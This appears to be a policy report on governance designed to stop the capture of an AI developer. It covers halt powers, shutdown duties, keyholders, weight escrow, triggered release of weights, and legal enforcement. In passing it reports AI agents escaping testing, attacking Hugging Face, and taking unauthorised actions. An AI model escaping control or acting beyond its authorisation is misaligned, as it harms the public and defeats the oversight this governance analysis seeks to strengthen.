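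The conditions for restarting the system should address whatever triggered the halt. After a halt for obstruction, for example, the guardians should receive what they asked for and have time to examine it before the system restarts. After a halt for a bypass, the company should first account for every unauthorised copy and suspend the executive responsible. Customers could get the older models back first.

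If whoever captured the developer is still in office when the stop ends, the stop has only delayed them. During the stop, the leadership should need the guardians' consent to dismiss staff, sign large contracts or amend the charter. Investors should not be able to use any override until the stop ends.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The best-documented halt power at a large AI developer belongs to a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in September 2024. Its members were then Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, retired general Paul Nakasone, former Sony chief lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo. The committee, along with the full board, had the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

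When OpenAI restructured a year later, it put this power into an agreement with the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company to give the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and Delaware's announcement includes the same condition (Delaware News, 2025). The committee's chair may attend all company board meetings. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement does not require the attorney general's consent.

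The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain recounts Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back. Most guardians can cite less than this, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. The company may have accepted the requests because it respects the committee, or because they caused little disruption.

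The agreement specifically mentions only halting releases. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but the contract setting out its approval right is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop a training run or block internal use of a model. A veto over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models still in training and testing. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, or that anyone told it about the earlier escapes.

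The members are also exposed to the same pressures. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) still described a four-member committee on which everyone except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the committee decides by majority, he would need the votes of two board members.

### The shutdown duty in California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to halt any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to describe in detail, in writing, the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown.

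The bill also required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or operate models. Those companies could then have stopped a model if the developer's own staff would not.

These duties would have been useful against an accident but much less useful against capture, because the developer's leaders wrote the shutdown conditions and decided whether events had met them. The bill did not name an independent keyholder or tell cluster operators when to act against a customer's wishes. The attorney general could have sought a court order, but a cluster operator's fine for a first violation could not exceed $50,000, which is trivial beside a contract worth billions. The developer's duties also gave way wherever they strictly conflicted with a federal government contract, which is a serious gap if the government is the one trying to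 capture the developer.

The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, a law on AI transparency. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked him to add shutdown controls to that law, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which criticizes the company's own reforms for remaining voluntary. The request may well have been sincere, since a legal duty would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

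### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August under stricter security requirements. It had separately slowed work on Astra, a model with strong hacking skills, and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

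Anthropic paused some training and testing after three incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The way training resumed is a reasonable example of restarting in stages. Most of it had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some environments would stay closed until staff had reviewed them by hand, and others until the company had an updated monitoring system.

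Neither company has published what its pause cost. Gizmodo provides a hint, reporting that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from early April. If all of them stayed until the end of August, that is about 60 person-years of work. But they moved before the July disclosures, so this figure reflects the work needed for better security more than the work lost to a pause. Both companies also stopped training and testing but kept running the products their customers were already paying for, and cutting off those customers would cost far more.

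In these accounts, the companies' own managers ordered the pauses. None of the accounts credits the pauses to OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust, although Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI gave its committee oversight of the investigation. Managers at both companies were evidently willing to give up weeks of training after a serious incident, but it is still unknown whether guardians could impose the same pause on managers who opposed it.

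### A promise the company could withdraw

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, once committed it to pause training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The withdrawal broke no rules, because the company had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

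A serious argument for the change is that if only the most careful developer pauses, less careful ones take the lead. But a promise that management can rewrite is least reliable when keeping it has become difficult. Anthropic paused some training a few months later anyway, which suggests that a short pause did not require the pledge. Without the pledge, though, managers who don't want to pause have one less rule to overcome.

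Not For Private Gain makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for stopping further development when a model reaches the most serious level. A newer framework from May 2026, which carries legal penalties if OpenAI breaks it, omits that commitment. OpenAI has since placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity without first updating the older policy to set out the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training, and promises to revise the policy.

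A designer can avoid this by putting the halt power in the charter and requiring the guardians' consent to any change. The designer could also delay changes by 90 days and prevent them from applying to disputes that have already begun.

### Customers and cloud partners

Shutting down a model does more harm when more people rely on it. A hospital may use it to sort urgent cases, and a power company may use it to schedule repairs. California's bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A captor could exploit this concern by signing up as many essential customers as possible and then arguing that nobody can safely turn the model off.

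The guardians should therefore approve the list of essential customers and keep it short. Those customers could continue on an older model, or on a separate service that the captor's staff cannot access. Every contract should state that a stop ordered under the charter is not a breach, and essential customers should practise working without the model at least once a year. These measures make the product a little harder to sell.

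Cloud partners may also hold copies of the weights to serve their own customers. The developer needs a register of every copy, with the name of someone at each partner who can suspend it. Each partner should accept orders directly from the keyholders and confirm within an hour that it has complied. A partner may hesitate if the chief executive's lawyers threaten to sue, so the contract should protect any partner that obeys a correctly signed order, even if an arbitrator later finds the stop unjustified. These measures cannot stop copies that the developer has already published or that somebody has stolen.

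### Rivals who carry on

A developer that halts its system lets competitors catch up. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that outsiders' powers to stop training and release should take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up, much as a treaty takes effect once enough countries ratify it. That could make it easier for each developer to agree, but a designer worried about capture may wait years for the others to sign.

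The objection about losing ground to rivals is much stronger against a long pause for general caution than against a stop in response to capture. If a captor controls the company, its lead over rivals is part of the danger, and the public loses little if that lead shrinks by a few weeks. The guardians would still take over a weaker business afterwards, so they should keep the stop as short as they can.

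### Keyholders who bargain

Keyholders could use the threat of a stop to make demands, because a stop can cost the company $550 million in three days. Under the three-person rule, three of them could hint that they will order one unless the company funds a favourite project or hires a friend. They might believe the cause is a good one. Captured keyholders could also offer to vote for an extension in exchange for a deal with the captor.

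Requiring a confirmed trigger removes most of this leverage, because keyholders cannot threaten a long stop without evidence of a listed event. They could still misuse the emergency stop that comes before confirmation. A keyholder who asks for anything in return for a vote should lose their seat, and the company should have to report the request to the other keyholders within a day. All seven keyholders should publish their votes and reasons once it is safe.

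The charter could also require five keyholders to agree before a second emergency stop is ordered on the same evidence. This requirement should not apply to new evidence. Otherwise a captor could provoke a false alarm, wait for the stop to end, and then act while the keyholders could do nothing.

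## Releasing the model publicly if leadership is compromised

A halt can keep a captured model out of use for a few weeks, but a captor who waits for it to end still has sole control of the model. A triggered release would end that advantage by publishing the weights after a listed event, such as an unauthorised change of control. The main aim is to deter capture, since there is less to gain from capturing a developer if doing so makes its most valuable asset public.

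### When the threat would deter

Suppose capturing a developer is worth $100 billion to someone, and $80 billion of that depends on nobody else having the model. Capture is worth only $20 billion to him if he is sure the keyholders would publish the model, and $60 billion if he thinks there is an even chance they would. In general, it is worth *V*(1 − *pe*), where *V* is the value of capture without a release, *e* is the fraction of that value that depends on exclusivity, and *p* is the captor's own estimate of the chance of release. He has a reason to go ahead if this exceeds what the capture would cost him.

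A threat to release the model deters a captor only if he knows about it and believes it. He won't believe it if the release depends on executives he can dismiss, so it has to be automatic or in the hands of people he doesn't control. An automatic system might publish the weights unless the guardians send it a signed message every week. The captor can't bribe the system, but he could force the guardians to keep signing, and it might publish the model by accident if they lose a password. Independent keyholders can prevent accidents, but they may be too afraid to act. Because nobody can undo a release, it should require confirmation that a triggering event has occurred and the approval of more keyholders than a short halt does.

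Releasing the model also works against a captor only if they mainly want exclusive access to it. Someone who wants the company's data centres or customers loses less from a release, and someone who wants to cause damage may not care who else has the model. A rival or foreign government without a copy would gain from a release, so it has a reason to fake the evidence that would trigger one.

### The Qt agreement

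The closest precedent involves Qt, a toolkit for building the windows and menus of applications. In the 1990s, KDE, a community that writes free desktop software, depended on Qt, which a company called Trolltech owned. In 1998, KDE and Trolltech created the KDE Free Qt Foundation to make sure Qt stayed available as free software.

The KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015) gives the foundation a permanent licence to publish Qt on terms that let anyone use the code, even in commercial products. The foundation promises not to use this licence unless its board unanimously decides to act, or the company goes twelve months without making an important free release, releasing a free counterpart to a paid version, or putting its published code under a free licence. The foundation must then give at least three months' notice, and it can publish only if the problem remains when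 the notice ends. Under the twelve-month conditions, a company that stops making free releases therefore has at least fifteen months before the foundation can publish.

The company and KDE each appoint two board members, and KDE's votes decide a tie, according to KDE. The company can therefore block action that needs a unanimous vote, but not action over a missed deadline. A new owner must accept the agreement before receiving the copyright, and the foundation can ask a court to enforce the terms instead of settling for damages. The arrangement has lasted through Qt's moves from Trolltech to Nokia, Digia and then The Qt Company.

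The foundation appears never to have used its right. On the foundation's 25th anniversary, KDE (2023) described the right as something to use "if necessary". *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024), a survey for the Open Source Initiative, concluded that the conditions for using it had not arisen.

The threat still affected what the company did. In January 2020, The Qt Company announced that it would offer long-term support releases, which provide fixes for an older version, only to paying customers. That April, Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2020), one of KDE's representatives on the foundation's board, warned in *Qt, Open Source and corona* that the company was considering delaying all free releases by twelve months, the longest the agreement allows. The company replied that such reports did not reflect its views or plans, according to *Qt and Open Source* (2020).

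The company went ahead with the narrower change. It first offered version 5.15.3 only to paying customers, then released it as open source one day before a full year had passed, according to Phoronix's *Commercial-Only Qt 5.15.3 LTS Now Released As Open-Source*. Two months before that release, Astals Cid (2022), in *Qt 5.15 LTS and KDE-Qt agreement*, interpreted the agreement as setting a deadline of 4 March 2022. Phoronix's *Qt 5.15.6 LTS Open-Source Version Released* describes the same one-day margin for version 5.15.6.

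This timing is good evidence that the agreement limited the delay, since the company had little other reason to publish on day 364. But the threat did not make it publish sooner than it had to. Schmidt-Wischhöfer also wrote that the company would reconsider the wider delay only in return for concessions, so it was now bargaining with the twelve months it was allowed.

An AI developer's guardians would be in a weaker position than KDE. KDE wanted Qt to be free anyway, so the company could easily believe that the foundation would act. The foundation also needs only permission to publish on new terms, because the code its licence covers is already public, whereas guardians would need a copy of the secret weights as well as permission to publish them.

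### Source-code escrow

Businesses use software escrow to protect themselves if a supplier fails. The agreement is usually between the supplier, the customer and the escrow company (techUK, 2024). If the customer claims a condition for release has occurred, the supplier can object in writing that it hasn't, or that the problem is over. If the supplier doesn't answer in time, most escrow companies may release the code, according to Escode's *What You Need to Know About the Software Escrow Release Process*. The customer then has to recreate the supplier's working environment before the code will run.

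Software escrow releases do happen. Escode's *The Case for Technology Escrow* describes a publishing company that wanted to maintain a product and keep selling it after its software supplier ran out of money. In Escode's *7 Myths About Software Escrow Debunked*, more than half of the companies asked about recent releases had hired the failed supplier's former programmers, which suggests that customers often need people as well as code. Escode sells escrow, so its examples don't show how often releases occur or succeed.

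The rule about silence works for a bankrupt supplier because it may have nobody left to reply, but a captor's lawyers would object the same day. An AI developer's escrow agreement should therefore send any objection to the judge who confirms the trigger for a halt, and an objection from the company's leaders should not stop the release by itself.

### Licences that turn open after a fixed term

A time-limited licence makes code open source without anyone having to decide to release it. Under SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1*, a standard text written by the database company MariaDB, people may read and modify the code immediately but need permission to use it in live products. An open-source licence then applies from a stated date or four years after the developer first published that version, whichever comes first. Schoen and colleagues list sixteen well-known projects that use the licence,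 most with delays of three or four years. The delay in a similar licence from the software company Sentry is two years. Unlike the Qt foundation's right, these terms regularly take effect, and captnemo.in publishes a feed of versions that have become open.

Under these licences, the code becomes open no matter who runs the company, so they don't punish capture. They do limit how long captors could keep a published version to themselves. Schoen and colleagues also found a small project, the Poké Classic Framework, whose code becomes open source if the original developer stops running a service based on it.

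Copying this method exactly would mean giving everyone the weights now and relying on a licence to restrict their use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models despite a licence prohibiting it. An AI developer would instead have to keep the weights secret until the date, so somebody outside the company would still need to hold a copy and publish it.

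### What to deposit

Someone who has never run the model may be unable to use the weights alone. The deposit should also include:

- the code that runs the model, including the part that turns text into numbers
- its settings, and instructions for dividing it among many chips
- the tools and safety filters that surround it in the company's products
- the results of safety tests, with known ways around its safeguards in a separate sealed file
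- the training code and data, if the recipients are supposed to be able to build a successor.

The training material would help all recipients, including those the company least wants to help, build new models, so a public release should probably leave it out.

Once a year, outside engineers should start the model using only the deposit and check that its answers match those of the live service. They could do this inside the developer's secure building, before sealing the files. Someone who has captured the developer might deposit damaged files or stop making deposits, so a deposit that is missed or fails the check should count as a trigger for public release, much as twelve months without a free release does for Qt.

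### Who could run it

Suppose a model has two trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The weights alone would fill two terabytes of memory, so running one copy would take two servers with 1.5 terabytes each. At $400,000 per server, that would cost $800,000. A university, a medium-sized company or a rich criminal group could afford that. Most other people would have to rent access from a cloud company.

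A captor with 100,000 such servers could run 50,000 copies for every one the university ran. The university would have the same model but could do only a tiny fraction of the work. A release therefore deters a captor least when his advantage comes from computing power rather than the model itself.

Recipients may also struggle to develop the model further. In 2023 HashiCorp moved its Terraform software from an open licence to the Business Source License, and some users continued the last open version as OpenTofu. They found corporate sponsors and planned to hire full-time developers. Schoen and colleagues believe most similar efforts have attracted less support. Training a successor to a frontier model would cost far more than maintaining Terraform, so the public might receive one good model but be unable to improve it much.

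### How quickly a release loses its effect

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, publishing a model one month after capture would end at most three months of exclusivity. After a fifteen-month wait like Qt's, or the four-year limit in MariaDB's licence, the public would receive a model that others had long since overtaken. MariaDB's *Trust and legal* suggests an earlier date for fast-changing software. For a frontier model, publication should follow the trigger within days.

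The lag can be longer for particular skills. Özcan and colleagues cite an earlier Epoch estimate from 2024 of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A developer may also have a stronger model that it has never offered to customers. A captor would probably want that model most, so deposits should cover internal models as well as products.

A captor can also keep training after the release. If he finishes a better model two months later, he regains his lead, and this time he has no reason to deposit a copy. Publishing one model may remove his lead for only a few weeks unless training of the next is also halted.

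### Another copy to steal

If each site with a full copy of the weights has a 2 per cent chance of theft each year, adding one escrow site raises the total risk from 2 to about 4 per cent, and adding five raises it to 11.

The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting the deposit and splitting the key into five parts, any three of which will open it. If a thief has a 2 per cent chance of obtaining each part, the chance of obtaining at least three is less than one in 10,000. As with the quorum for a halt, a shared weakness, such as the same flawed software, would make the risk much higher.

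### The case against public release

Publishing the weights gives them to criminals and hostile governments as well as to the captor's opponents, and nobody can take them back. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explained the problem in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, when models were much weaker. A company that provides a model over the internet can filter dangerous requests and restrict its users, but anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model for new harmful uses without oversight. The developer also can't make anyone install a fix for a flaw it discovers later.

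With ordinary software, publication has tended to help defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues expected this to change as models improved, partly because flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to repair. They thought the models available in 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, but that some coming soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Özcan and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion, and added that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it.

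By September 2026 at least one developer believed it had such a model. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability as Critical, its highest level. If somebody published Astra's weights, anyone with enough equipment could try to remove its safeguards and use it for hacking. Hospitals and power companies would have little time to repair their systems before the first attacks.

Releasing the model would end the captor's monopoly on it, but he would still have the model, the computers and many of the people who know it best. If he were part of a government, a wave of cyberattacks using the released model might give him an excuse to claim emergency powers.

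The danger of release also makes the threat harder to believe. Guardians chosen for their concern about safety would hesitate to publish a model like Astra, and a captor could guess this. The threat is therefore least convincing for the most powerful models, which are the ones most worth capturing. An automatic release would be more believable, but it would remove the last chance to prevent a disaster.

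### Whether secret control would be worse

Supporters of release can reply that one group's secret control of such a model may be more dangerous than wide access. A group with sole access to a model with exceptional hacking skills could break into other people's systems while outsiders didn't know what the model could do. If many organisations had the model, they could use it to find and repair the weaknesses such a group would exploit, and test it for hidden behaviour. Seger and colleagues accept that open release can spread control over AI, although they prefer less risky ways to do so.

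Keeping one model secret may also achieve little if others publish similar ones. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic kept its Opus 4 model closed and warned that it could help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's open R1 model scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks did not match Anthropic's measures of risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous.

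Threatening to release the model can be worthwhile even if carrying out the threat would do more harm than good. Suppose a captor with sole control would do $1,000 billion of harm. A release would prevent $200 billion of it but cause $500 billion of new harm, for a total of $1,300 billion. If the chance of capture is 2 per cent a year without the threat, the expected harm is $20 billion a year. If the threat halves that chance, the expected harm from capture falls to $13 billion. A 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a mistaken release adds $2.5 billion, bringing the total to $15.5 billion. But if the threat reduces the chance of capture only to 1.8 per cent, the total is $25.9 billion. In this example, the threat has to prevent about a third of captures to be worthwhile.

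There is no good evidence that a commitment to release the model would prevent that many takeovers. The Qt agreement influenced an ordinary company that wanted to keep selling its software, whereas someone willing to seize an AI developer may accept much greater losses. For a model at the Critical level, the case against publication seems much stronger. Publishing a weaker model is safer, but competitors may soon offer something similar, so the captor may lose little. Public release makes most sense for a model that is well ahead in ordinary commercial work but adds little to anyone's ability to do serious harm, and few such models may exist.

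### Milder triggers

A designer can choose a trigger that takes away part of the captor's advantage without giving the newest model to everyone.

| What the keyholders do | What the captor loses | Who else could misuse the model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the newest weights | Sole possession | Anyone with enough computers |
| Send the newest weights to several custodians | Sole possession | The custodians, and anyone who steals from them |
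| Publish an older model | Some of his hold over customers | Anyone with enough computers, but with a weaker model |
| Publish records and safety findings | Secrecy | Few people, if reviewers remove methods of attack |

The Qt foundation may already have a choice of this kind. KDE (2004) announced that Qt "will be released" under the permissive licence if free releases ever stopped, but the 2015 agreement allows the foundation to publish without requiring it to. *Changes to Qt offering* (Terrier, 2020) quotes Thiago Macieira, another participant in a Qt discussion, who argued that the foundation could give the code to a single organisation to restart commercial development.

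An AI developer's keyholders could send the weights to, say, two universities and the public AI safety institutes of two countries. Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only approved researchers download risky models, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with sensitive data. They also describe closed environments where people can work with a model without obtaining its weights. The institutions holding the weights could use such an environment to let the makers of important software find and repair flaws before the captor exploits them. This would provide much of the defensive benefit of a public release without deliberately giving criminals the model.

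Each custodian would need suitable computers and very good security, and a custodian might sell its copy or refuse to delete it after the crisis. A rival developer would have the equipment, but it would gain from receiving the model, so it should have no say in whether the trigger has occurred.

Publishing an older model is safer but deters less. If open models are four months behind, a year-old model probably has no lead for the captor to lose. Publishing it could still let customers keep using a familiar product without paying the captor. That is close to the usual purpose of escrow, to protect people who depend on a supplier.

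Publishing records would help most against a captor who relies on secrecy. Employees, suppliers and courts could learn what had happened from board minutes and access logs, and publishing safety findings could warn the public about what the model can do. Reviewers should remove personal information and methods of attack each time the company deposits records, because there would be no time to do so during a crisis.

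A charter could combine these steps. The keyholders might publish the records as soon as a judge confirmed that the trigger had been met, then send the weights to custodians if the captor was still in charge a week later. The charter could limit public release to models that an outside evaluator had cleared when they were deposited, before a dispute could bias the evaluation.

### Legal obstacles

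Giving away a company's main asset harms its creditors. A lender may have a claim on the weights, and a bankruptcy court can freeze the company's property or reverse some gifts made shortly before the company failed. US courts often refuse to enforce clauses that take effect because a company has become insolvent, so insolvency is a poor trigger for a release. The Qt agreement grants the foundation its licence at the start but makes it wait to use it, and KDE says the agreements survive bankruptcy. An AI developer could grant its custodians a similar licence before it borrows, and tell its lenders about the licence.

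Investors own shares, not the model's weights, but a release could destroy much of the shares' value. They would have weaker grounds for complaint if the charter already allowed for a release when they invested and the company had explained the risk, though they would probably also pay less for the shares. If a mistaken release would cost shareholders $400 billion and has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $2 billion a year.

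Directors have to use their own judgment about the company's interests, so a court might object if they promised in advance to give away its most valuable property. A public benefit corporation has more room to make this promise, especially if its stated purpose includes preventing any one group from controlling powerful AI. Putting the promise in the original charter is safer than having a later board agree to it by contract.

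An AI developer may not have the right to publish everything it deposits. The Qt agreement covers only the parts of Qt that the company owns or has permission to license, and requires outside contributors to sign terms that give this permission. The AI developer would need similar terms from its software and data suppliers, and from any partner that helped build the model.

Export controls may restrict the milder option, depositing the model with custodians, more than a public release. American rules have generally exempted openly published technology, but a private transfer to a custodian abroad may need a licence. The government could also change the rules, or forbid publication of a model with strong hacking skills. A developer should seek approval for foreign custodians before the first deposit. If it can't get approval, it may have to use custodians in one country, whose government could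 then pressure all of them.

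## Making the rules enforceable

Someone who captures a company can ignore its rules until somebody takes the company to court. For each rule, a designer should ask who can sue, in which court, what the court could order, and who could change the rule before the case begins.

### Who can sue

| Where the promise is | Who can usually sue | What a court can order | Who can change it first |
|---|---|---|---|
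| A nonprofit's charter | The state attorney general and the nonprofit's own directors | Compliance, removal of directors, return of assets | The nonprofit's board, sometimes after notifying the state |
| A public benefit corporation's charter | Stockholders above a threshold | Orders to the directors, or payments to the company | The board and a majority of stockholders |
| A purpose trust | An enforcer named in the trust document or appointed by a court | Orders to the trustees, or their removal | Whoever the trust document names |
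| A contract with an outside party | The parties, and anyone the contract entitles to enforce it | Usually money, sometimes performance | The parties, by agreement |
| A published policy | Nobody under the policy itself, but a state can sue if it misled the public | Penalties and changes in conduct | Management |

Attorneys general enforce charities' promises because the people a charity is meant to help are usually too numerous and scattered to do it themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charitable assets in California, even if the nonprofit is incorporated elsewhere.

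An attorney general has a staff of lawyers and can demand documents, but is also an elected politician whose state may depend on the company's success. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, but a designer can't assume that every attorney general would do the same.

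Stockholders who together own at least 2 per cent of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue over neglect of its public purpose. Once the company lists on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 2 per cent is about $17 billion. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Listing therefore makes it much easier for a safety-minded fund to bring a case, though winning would still be hard because directors have wide discretion.

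The company might also drop the public purpose before anyone sues. Delaware required a two-thirds vote for this until 2020, but now a simple majority is enough unless the charter requires more. A drafter can restore the two-thirds threshold in the charter and also require the guardians' consent.

A purpose trust needs a named enforcer because it has no beneficiaries. According to Anthropic, the company can enforce its trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both have more reason to sue trustees who do too much than to sue those who do too little. A better enforcer might be an outside organisation with its own legal budget and a right to see the trustees' records.

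A contract can give rights to almost anyone, including the keyholders who order a halt. Courts usually award money for a broken contract, which doesn't help keyholders who need a cloud supplier to switch off a model immediately. The contract should therefore state that money would be an inadequate remedy and that the keyholders may ask for an immediate court order. The developer and its supplier should also need the keyholders' consent to change or cancel the contract. Every promise in the table needs the same protection, because a right to sue is of little use if the defendant can remove it first.

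### OpenAI's promises to two states

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for about twenty commitments. The table lists the main terms of the memorandum that OpenAI's nonprofit signed with the California Attorney General.

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The company's mission will match the nonprofit's, and the company will publish the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles | The state receives notice of a change to the company's mission but has no veto |
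| Safety | Directors will consider only the mission on safety and security, and the nonprofit's safety committee will have an approval right | The contract defining that right is not public |
| Directors | Most of the company's directors will be independent, and a second director will serve only the nonprofit | The company's own board decides who is independent |
| Resources | The company will give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The nonprofit's board, which settles disagreements, overlaps heavily with the company's |
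| Notice | The state will have 21 days' warning before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California | Three weeks is very little time to review a complicated transaction |
| Reporting | The company will publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and senior staff will meet the attorney general every quarter | The memorandum does not say what the report must contain |

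Delaware's review of the restructuring took 384 days, about eighteen times as long as the 21-day notice period. California has some protection against being rushed, because the notice period does not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But if he objected to a transaction, he would have to persuade the nonprofit or ask a court to stop it.

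Delaware's conditions are similar but sometimes stronger. California's memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter, while Delaware's conditions commit it to using the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. One of those principles is to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. A rival could not easily sue OpenAI to enforce that promise, and a court would struggle to decide when a project was close enough.

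The California memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. But a future attorney general could agree to end it, and the memorandum does not require either side to tell the public. It also lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares on which its control depends. The board would have to give notice if that changed who controlled the company, but it would not need the state's permission.

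The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the state could ask for an order requiring OpenAI to comply. The attorney general also relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and reserved his rights, so he could reopen his objection if the company had misled him, but undoing a restructuring after investors have put in billions of dollars would be very difficult. A court judgment containing the same terms would have been stronger, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt, and changing the terms would normally require the judge's approval.

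### The first year

Much of OpenAI's compliance is hard for outsiders to check. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 undertakings and found that OpenAI was complying with five. It presumed the company was complying with eight more, because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The eight presumed cases include some of the most important terms, such as the safety committee's approval right and the regular meetings with the attorneys general.

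One of the three possible breaches concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions. The campaign argues that OpenAI's handling of the escaped agents before the attack on Hugging Face casts doubt on whether the company was following that rule. The suspicion is reasonable, but a badly run test does not prove that directors put profit first, since they may not have known about it.

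The evidence is stronger on resources. In September the nonprofit still had no chief executive and no staff publicly assigned to overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant that the nonprofit has no oversight role. But a nonprofit board that leaves safety to the company it oversees is unlikely to ask for its own staff.

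The third possible breach concerns the directors' independence. OpenAI meets a narrow definition of independence because Altman is the only manager on the board. The campaign objects that most of the directors have other business ties to OpenAI or interests in the industry. The company's board decides for itself whether its directors are independent, so the state would have to show that the board's judgment was wrong.

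Christiano's appointment met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director, but *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI has satisfied the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) had already reported experts' warnings that the for-profit company could end up making the decisions despite the nonprofit's formal control.

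Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, whereas Not For Private Gain found no change since the restructuring. Both can be right, because the memorandum protects the mission as it stood in the nonprofit's charter at the restructuring and would not restore a word that had already been removed.

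OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the agreements in an April 2026 letter to both attorneys general, warning that Musk's lawsuit could undermine them, according to NDTV Profit. In May, a coalition of California groups asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the agreement protected it from conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project. Bonta had promised in 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, but his 2026 lawsuit relied on other laws.

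### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack and then served a subpoena, which *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents. On 16 November 2026 he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, and obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

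California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, including misleading statements about its safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Any business could face these claims, whether or not it had signed an agreement with the state.

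The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more than the penalties.

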